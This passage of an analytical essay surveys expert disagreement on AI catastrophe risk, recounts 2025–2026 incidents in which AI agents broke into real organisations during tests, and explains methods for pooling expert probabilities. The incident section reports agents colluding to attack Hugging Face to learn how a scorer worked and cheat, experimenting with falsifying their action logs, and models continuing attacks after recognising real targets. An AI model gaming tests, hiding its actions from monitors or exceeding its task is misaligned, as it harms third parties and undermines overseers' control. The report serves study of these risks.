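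A better test is to teach people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each respondent a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and hardly changed their minds either. This counts against ignorance as the main explanation, at least for people like them.

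### Arguments on a podcast

Surveys record what people believe, but usually not the reasoning behind it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to reconstruct that reasoning from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. For each task, a Claude model and a DeepSeek model worked separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers.

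The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into five types:

- current facts
- forecasts
- beliefs about causes
- definitions
- values

Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs. They removed 40 in which the same person had made both arguments, leaving 9,182. In 7,526 of these, or 82%, a single person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

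The models then looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled another one. In the average pair, beliefs about causes made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises, so they were heavily overrepresented among the roots. Current facts were underrepresented, since they made up 38.6% of the premises.

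One example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. On the podcast, LeCun argued that the risks, including rogue superintelligence, AI-made bioweapons and mass persuasion, are overstated and manageable. He expected powerful AI to arrive gradually. He also expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters do, and new techniques to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He described history as a "cat and mouse game" in which new technologies meet countermeasures.

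Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, while modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. Mathematical proofs could never give complete certainty about such a system, which could also store parts of its code elsewhere. People can recover from ordinary cybersecurity mistakes, but he thinks an existential failure allows no second attempt.

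Koçak and colleagues trace the conflict to a forecast, a causal question and a factual question. The forecast is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. The causal question is whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable. The factual question is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that nobody can recover from. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so they don't disagree about values here.

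That last root of the disagreement seems to be more about which comparison to use than about facts, since the two men can agree about every past technology and still disagree about whether AI is comparable. There may also be a dispute about definitions that the models did not identify. A risk can be manageable even if nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Banks, for example, manage fraud but can't guarantee that none will happen. Someone could therefore accept much of what both men said, unless a single failure would be fatal, so it matters a great deal whether recovery is possible.

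LeCun's argument also applies to both misuse and loss of control. If techniques spread quickly, as the short lag between closed and open models suggests, it matters less which company or government builds AGI first.

Across the debate, the most common pessimistic explanation, given by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. On the other side, 10 speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and some argued that a designed system would lack the drives that evolution gave animals. This last argument is very close to Field's view of AI as a tool.

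The 82% is a share of pairs of conclusions, so it doesn't mean that 82% of experts disagree. A guest whose optimistic conclusion clashes with 100 pessimistic ones appears in 100 pairs. The sample also consists of one host's guests, and that host tends to invite prominent people with strong opinions. Some pairs compare a remark from years ago with a recent one, and the earlier speaker may have changed their mind since.

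Using language models adds other problems. The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the low figure for values depends heavily on the models guessing them correctly. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments. Their review is a useful check on whether the models read the transcripts properly, but it is harder to decide whether two people who never spoke to each other really disagree.

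Koçak and colleagues point out that the institute's adversarial collaboration also found disagreements about causes and forecasts rather than moral conflict. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring. But the institute's participants also differed over how far to trust long theoretical arguments, a disagreement that doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

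The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 edition gave two requirements for loss of control, that a system *could* undermine human control and that it *would*. Experiments can test whether a system is able to copy itself or get round its monitoring, but it is harder to establish whether it would do so outside a test, because a capable system might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

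Some forecasts can be checked once their deadlines pass. In one tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9%. Researchers can already test some of the causal claims on a small scale, such as whether LeCun's AI assistants protect people from manipulation by other AI systems. They can also observe recovery from small failures, but that is much weaker evidence about recovery from a failure that disables the people who would have to respond. There may be no safe way to get evidence about that kind of failure.

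More data won't settle what "control" means. If one expert requires a guarantee and another requires only a good chance of correcting mistakes, they can watch the same system for ten years and still disagree about whether it is under control. Data also won't settle whether it would be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would consider it bad. On these questions, experts need to state their definitions before they compare probabilities.

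Values matter more in some AI debates than in this one. Koçak and colleagues also examined arguments about AI companions, where the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that a chatbot could reduce loneliness. He still preferred human company, so measuring loneliness wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

In the debate over extinction, values matter mainly when people decide what to do. One of the institute's sceptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". People can therefore support the same measures despite disagreeing enormously about the probability. Others agree on the probability but differ over how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. Values also matter in deciding who should build AGI. Even if everyone agreed that a military would be less likely than a company to lose control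 of AGI but more likely to use it to keep a dictator in power, they would still have to decide which risk they would rather take.

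## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study wanted real examples before giving much weight to arguments about AI escaping control. Since then, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have broken into the computers of real organisations. Five of these cases have detailed public records, mostly from the companies that built the models.

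### Five break-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, so the group had to check Claude's results.

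The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation.

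Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out the answers by other means, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the setup. Three models broke into real systems:

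- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

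| Case | Builder | Operator | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the operator lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Company (Anthropic) | State-sponsored group | Yes | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Company (OpenAI) | OpenAI, during a test | No | Yes, for days, but OpenAI regained it |
| Opus 4.7 break-in | Company (Anthropic) | Anthropic, during a test | No | Partly: it continued after identifying the target as real |
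| Mythos 5 package | Company (Anthropic) | Anthropic, during a test | No | Partly: it acted outside the test without anyone noticing |
| Research model break-in | Company (Anthropic) | Anthropic, during a test | No | Briefly: it stopped without being told to |

In all five cases, people had asked AI systems to hack, but only the espionage group wanted them to hack real victims. Misuse of AI systems and unauthorised action by them have therefore both happened on the commercial route. All the models were closed and built by companies, so the table contains no direct evidence about military builders or open-weight models.

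The espionage campaign is still relevant to arguments about states. A state-sponsored group chose the victims and a company supplied the model, so people who distrust either states or companies can cite it. The 2009 survey covered only who *built* the system, so this case would have counted under companies.

### How far the operators lost control

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest candidate for a loss of control. OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents exchanging messages through an internal service, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the company discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving each other messages again.

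OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of the locked-out agents took the error message as a sign that the server was overloaded, and waited. OpenAI noticed new suspicious activity on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to parts of its own systems, and on 20 July it linked its models to the Hugging Face attack.

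OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents during the attack, which is enough for loss of control under the EU code. The 2026 international report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The attack doesn't meet that definition, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could have shut them down at any point, though it didn't know that it needed to. OpenAI reported shutting down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July.

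Anthropic also did not discover its test cases until late July, about three months after the earliest one. None of the five cases was an irrecoverable loss of control, though some of the damage may be permanent. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts, but found signs that the group had already given other teams its access to victims' networks.

### Misaligned models or badly designed tests

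People who see early evidence of loss of control emphasise what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small, successful tests.

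OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Krystal Jackson, who works at the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warned in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

Others mainly blame the tests and the people running them. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Fortune (2026) describes the AI as "just completing a task" and quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Anthropic calls its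 own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

Bad test design gave the agents the opportunity to attack a company, and much of their motive. It doesn't explain why they chose to attack when they could have reported that the task was impossible. Customers also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. OpenAI found that this kind of rule-breaking had already become more common during training, before the July test, partly because the training had rewarded it.

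The cases are better judged separately, using Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes. The Hugging Face attack fits misalignment, because the agents' written reasoning showed that they knew they were outside their task. The research model's break-in looks like a mistake, because the model stopped once it understood the situation. The Mythos 5 case is harder to classify. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

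Opus 4.7 is closer to misalignment than Anthropic's overall description suggests. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. Anthropic says it did so because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise. However, Anthropic's more detailed account reports that reasoning in only two runs, so the explanation doesn't cover the other two.

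None of the evidence shows agents pursuing power for its own sake. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Someone worried about instrumental convergence would reply that the concern is about agents seeking power as a means to other goals, and that the OpenAI agents collected passwords and took over servers for a trivial one. One of the best cruxes in the institute's study was whether testers would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about acquiring resources, but it doesn't settle the other two abilities.

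It is also unclear whether more capable models will behave better. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped after recognising a real target, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Persistence is useful in a product, so developers will probably keep training for it.

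OpenAI calls the attack an outlier. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from its public products made its models less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. That is reassuring for its customers, but these protections aren't part of the model's weights, so someone running a stolen or published copy could leave them out. This gives opponents of open release a reason to care about the incident, even though the model was closed.

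A fuller investigation might show how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the test. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes would work. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded both lines of inquiry, as well as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

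### Why counts of incidents can't rank the routes

The five cases don't show that companies are more dangerous builders than militaries or open-source projects. Companies run most of the strongest systems, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong. They also keep detailed records and publish some of what they find.

Anthropic's count of these test break-ins shows how much such totals depend on who looks. Anthropic had publicly reported none by early July 2026 and three by the end of the month. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Neither of the two victims it could reach in July had detected the break-in. Anthropic began looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, and without that disclosure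 its total might still be zero.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose about misuse. An index of cybersecurity reports lists 37 labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, each like the one Anthropic gave the espionage group. A company that published nothing would look much safer in a simple count.

Incident counts also depend on what a register treats as one event. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three break-ins in a single entry and attributes them to misconfigured tests. An AI system wrote that description, and the OECD doesn't present it as an official view. A count of entries would give one incident, even though the tests had at least three victims.

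A military would have strong reasons to keep a similar failure secret, and its victims might never learn who was responsible. When attackers use an open model, the victim may see the attack but be unable to tell which model carried it out, and no developer has a record of the requests. Anthropic caught the group behind the espionage campaign because the group was using Claude, but it couldn't see what the group did with other models. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect.

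Ranking the routes would require incident rates for similar systems doing similar work, with a similar chance of detection. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is of little use without comparable rates for military systems and open models.

Outside investigators reduce the reliance on companies' own accounts, but companies have controlled what the investigators see. OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation could cover, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions. Because there was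 far too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to veto a METR assessment of its August risk report but made no redactions. Under newer terms, six METR employees will be able to publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This should make Anthropic's future disclosures more reliable, but it may also make Anthropic look worse than less open developers.

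### Expert opinion before and after

The surveys described earlier cannot show whether these events changed experts' minds, because even the most recent one, which polled national-security professionals, closed the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Analysts interviewed by ABC News in September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, disagreed sharply about whether AI might escape control and kill millions of people. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". These are individual opinions, and the article doesn't include earlier estimates from the same people.

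The Institute for Security and Technology could learn something useful by asking its 111 respondents again how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. It would need to tell them whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a case of this, because respondents who thought it did could answer 100% without having become more worried about the future. An unchanged median would also be hard to interpret, since some of the experts may have expected such an incident and allowed for it in their first answer.

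## Ways of comparing and combining expert judgements

Asking the same 111 people the same question again would allow a fair comparison, but usually the people, the question or both are different. Two probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same event and time limit, and come from experts who were drawn from the same population and had to make the same assumptions.

### What has to match

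Comparisons between forecasts depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters both thought AI was about four to six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the two groups' forecasts for the same event. Someone who compared the specialists' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity would wrongly conclude that the two groups almost agreed.

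Other definitions of catastrophe are much looser. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses the word for several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, while the Delphi panel's threshold was a $100 billion loss. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that AI will cause a loss of that size by 2100, a 10% chance that it will kill several million people and a 0.5% chance that it will cause extinction. These invented figures are consistent with each other, but three studies that define "catastrophe" differently could report probabilities for this expert that differ by a factor of up to 120.

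How much expert opinion appears to change also depends on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Experts can still disagree when they use the same definition. According to the same report, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

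Arithmetic can sometimes correct for different time limits. If the risk is the same every year, a 33% chance within ten years implies a chance within five years of

1 − √(1 − 0.33) ≈ 18%

However, few experts think the risk from AI is constant. Someone who expects AGI to take eight years, and most of the danger to come after it, would give much less than 18%.

Experts who agree can also give different numbers if only one of their estimates is conditional. Suppose one expert says there is a 2% chance of an AGI catastrophe by 2050, and another says the chance is 10% if somebody builds AGI by then. If both see a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, they agree, because 20% of 10% is 2%. The 2009 figures for each builder need the same care, because the risk if AGI comes by a given route differs from that route's contribution to total risk, which also depends on how likely the route is.

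No formula for combining estimates corrects for who was surveyed. The safety leaders' median of 25% and the AI researchers' 10% may both accurately reflect what those groups think. Averaging them would describe a hypothetical group made up equally of safety leaders and AI researchers.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose five experts answer the same question with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The three most common ways to combine these probabilities give quite different results.

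| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 19.6% |
| Median | The middle answer in order of size, or the mean of the middle two if n is even | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = O / (1 + O) | 8.4% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, or o = p / (1 − p). For these experts the odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is about 0.0000063, and the fifth root of that is 0.0913. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0913 / 1.0913, or 8.4%.

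*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this rule, also called logarithmic pooling, in a simpler way. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 91%, so the rule gives far more weight to differences between small probabilities than the mean does.

The choice of rule for combining estimates matters less when probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of three weather models with estimates of 10%, 25% and 70% for the chance of a hurricane. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 31%. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from well below 1% to above 90%, so the choice of rule can change the combined estimate severalfold.

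### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct rule for combining estimates depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related. The mean is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. For example, if the five experts each have a different theory of how advanced AI will behave, and exactly one theory is right, with all five equally likely, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 19.6%.

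*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the person thinks one of the experts is simply right, it is hard to argue against using the mean.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have looked at the same evidence and weighed it differently. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's policy centre recommends it for such cases in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose all five experts learn of a test result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so each of them doubles their odds. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, and the pooled probability rises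 from 8.4% to 15.4%, the same as if the pooled figure were updated directly. The arithmetic mean gives 26.2% if each expert updates first, but 32.8% if the pooled figure of 19.6% is updated instead.

This property, called external Bayesianity, is attractive, but the rule has a serious weakness when someone gives an extreme answer. If a sixth expert says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds drops from 8.4% to 0.4%, while the mean only falls to 16.3%. If the sixth expert says 0%, the pooled figure is zero whatever the others think. The rule works well if the sixth expert has excellent evidence, but badly if they chose a tiny number to express contempt for the question.

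The median is the easiest rule to defend when some answers may be careless, because one person can't move it very far in a large sample. If the highest of the five answers were 99% instead of 70%, the median would still be 5%. But the median can jump when opinion is divided. If three people say 1% and two say 50%, the median is 1%, but it becomes 50% if one of the three switches to 50%.

None of these rules is right if the experts have judged different events. With mitigations, the Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for misalignment. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is then between 12% and 21%, depending on how far the two overlap. The average of the two figures, 10.5%, is below that range.

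### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds and then make it more extreme by raising it to a power greater than one, a step known as extremising. A power of 1.5 lowers the five experts' pooled figure from 8.4% to 2.7%, and a power of 2 lowers it to 0.8%.

The argument for making a combined estimate more extreme than the average is that each expert may have only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each independently finds something that moves them to 70%. Someone who knew both findings should be more confident than either of them. The combined odds are (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. Averaging would leave the answer at 70% because it ignores that the findings are independent.

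Studies cited by Tammet and colleagues found that extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) partly explains this. When experts have different information and their forecasts are pooled by a rule very similar to averaging log-odds, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt.

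For rare events it can go in entirely the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that moves them to 5%. Combining the evidence correctly requires counting the shared starting point only once:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

Here π is the starting probability. The result is odds of 0.27, or a probability of about 22%. Extremising the experts' pooled 5% with a power of 2 gives 0.3%, because this method treats any probability below 50% as evidence against the event, even though both experts had found evidence *for* it.

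AI experts have no agreed starting probability for a catastrophe. They also read many of the same papers, which weakens the argument that each has separate evidence. Extremising their estimates therefore seems hard to justify, even though it works in tournaments on ordinary political questions.

### Two camps behind one figure

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic initially gave a probability of 0.1% and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The mean is 12.55%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%, but neither number represents either camp's view. A panel whose members all gave 12.55% would have the same mean, but they would have no dispute for further evidence to settle.

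Lohn argues that a probability also doesn't show how much an expert knows. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone who thinks the hidden sides are probably similar would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the visible sides only establish a chance of at least 1/6, which Lohn calls "Belief". All three hidden sides could have stars, so the evidence doesn't rule out a chance as high as 4/6, which he calls "Plausibility".

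Lohn would record an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability is C / (C + N). An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, although the first thinks the evidence is complete and the second has almost none. Lohn shows that the two camps could even have the same C, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more evidence against catastrophe. The sceptics' probability would still be 0.1% and the other camp's 25%.

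Nobody asked the participants for these extra numbers, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Rosenberg and colleagues' account of the debate suggests a more ordinary disagreement about the case for catastrophe, and Lohn accepts that the concerned group probably had higher Belief. He proposes that anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

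Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. An analyst who has only the original two numbers must choose between these treatments, and the choice can change the result by a factor of ten.

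### Weighting experts by performance

All of these calculations gave every expert the same weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a different approach, known as the classical model. Analysts first test the experts on "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analysts know the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

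An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates divide the possible answers to a question into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times across 20 seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert did. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 8 and 2 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose middle ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 and score about one in 700,000.

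Analysts also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. This keeps experts from earning a high weight just by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and analysts can set it to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff. They then take a weighted average of the experts' judgements on the questions they want answered.

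Calibration scores can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few experts often get nearly all the weight. Suppose that, based on the seed questions, the expert who said 1% got a weight of 0.7, the one who said 20% got 0.3, and everyone else got zero. The pooled figure would be 6.7%, compared with 19.6% under equal weights. If the expert who said 70% had done best on the seed questions, the pooled figure could be close to 70%.

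Judging experts by their answers to seed questions, which have answers that are known or soon will be, is reasonable when those questions resemble the real ones. An engineer who makes good estimates of how often one kind of valve fails can probably do so for a similar valve. No comparable questions exist for losing control of an AGI. Analysts could ask about benchmark scores, chip sales or the number of security incidents next year, but an expert who is good at those may have no special insight into whether a much more capable system would deceive people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a general lack of resolved forecasts in the field for checking calibration.

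The choice of questions used to test accuracy would also affect which group gets more weight. Specialists beat superforecasters on the 2022 tournament's four questions about AI progress, so weights based on those questions would move a pooled estimate of extinction towards the specialists' 3%. Weights based on all 38 questions with known answers would leave the estimate roughly unchanged, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament's record doesn't show which set of weights would be better.

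Performance tests might still identify experts who are wildly overconfident about everything. That would be a good reason to examine their reasoning more closely, but a weaker reason to ignore it.

Equal weights are simpler, and analysts can't adjust them to get the result they want. But the result still depends on how many people from each camp take part, which the organisers decide. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side. If it had invited 20 concerned participants and two sceptics, and everyone had given their camp's median, the mean would have been about 23%. With two concerned participants and 20 sceptics, it would have been about 2%.

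### Combining rankings of the routes

An expert may be unable to give a probability but still be willing to say which builder is the most dangerous. Suppose three experts rank the routes from most to least dangerous:

| | Most dangerous | Middle | Least dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Open | Military | Commercial |
| Expert B | Military | Commercial | Open |
| Expert C | Commercial | Open | Military |

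A Borda count gives each route two points for every first place and one for every second place. Here each route gets three points, so they tie.

Analysts can also compare the routes in pairs. Experts A and C think the open route is more dangerous than the military one, A and B think the military route is more dangerous than the commercial one, and B and C think the commercial route is more dangerous than the open one. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so the majority views don't produce a consistent ranking even though each expert has one.

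Kendall's W measures how well a set of rankings agree, from 0 to 1. For m experts and n options it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

To find S, analysts add up the ranks that each option received, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and add up the squares. Here each route received ranks of 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. All the differences are therefore zero, and so are S and W.

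W can be zero without a cycle. If two experts rank open first, military second and commercial third, and two others give the reverse order, W is zero even though the experts within each pair agree completely. As with pooled probabilities, people need to see the individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

The two methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose three experts rank the routes, from most to least feared, as open, military, commercial, and two rank them as military, commercial, open. Open beats each of the others by three votes to two. But the Borda count gives military seven points, open six and commercial two, because two experts put open last and nobody puts military last. A report could accurately describe either open or military as the group's most feared route.

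The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, with at least three options and at least two people. No such rule can meet all of these requirements:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
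- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Pairwise majorities fail because they don't always produce a consistent ranking. The Borda count always produces one, allowing for ties, but it breaks the rule that the order of two routes should depend only on how experts rank that pair. In the five-expert example, it puts military above open. If analysts removed the commercial route and no expert changed their mind about the other two, open would rank above military. Adding a university laboratory to the three routes from 2009 could therefore change the order of open and military in a Borda count.

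The theorem doesn't mean that experts' rankings are useless or that most groups end up in a cycle. If 18 of 20 experts put the military first, any sensible method will too. It also doesn't apply directly to probabilities, which contain more information than rankings. Suppose the three experts in the cycle gave these chances of a bad outcome:

| | Open | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
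| Expert B | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Expert C | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 28% | 23% | 17% |

The means do have an order, with open the most dangerous, but it matches Expert A's order exactly because A gave by far the largest number. The 2009 survey collected probabilities for each builder, so it could have included a similar ranking, but that ranking might have depended on one or two very worried people.

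*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey in which eight researchers gave mixed rankings of five scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system persuades someone at an AI company to make a decision that weakens human control: a chief executive relaxes safety standards, a research director drops a promising safety programme, an engineer approves flawed code, a security engineer smuggles out a model's weights, or an analyst suppresses important alerts.

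Each scenario received every rank from most to least risky from at least one participant, except that nobody ranked the research director scenario as the riskiest. Some of this disagreement came from different assumptions. In judging the flawed code, one person expected automated monitors to catch the problem, while others seem to have assumed that it had already reached the engineer. Participants were less confident in their rankings than in their other answers. Of the six who gave a substantive explanation for their ranking, four mentioned how effective the persuasion would be.

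One participant used the scale backwards, and Levy and colleagues corrected the answers after checking with that person. Among eight people, one reversed ranking can move a scenario's average position by half a place out of five. Levy and colleagues left out a ninth participant, who hadn't explained any answers. They also published each participant's rankings and reasons, which are more useful than an overall order from such a small and divided group.

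### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

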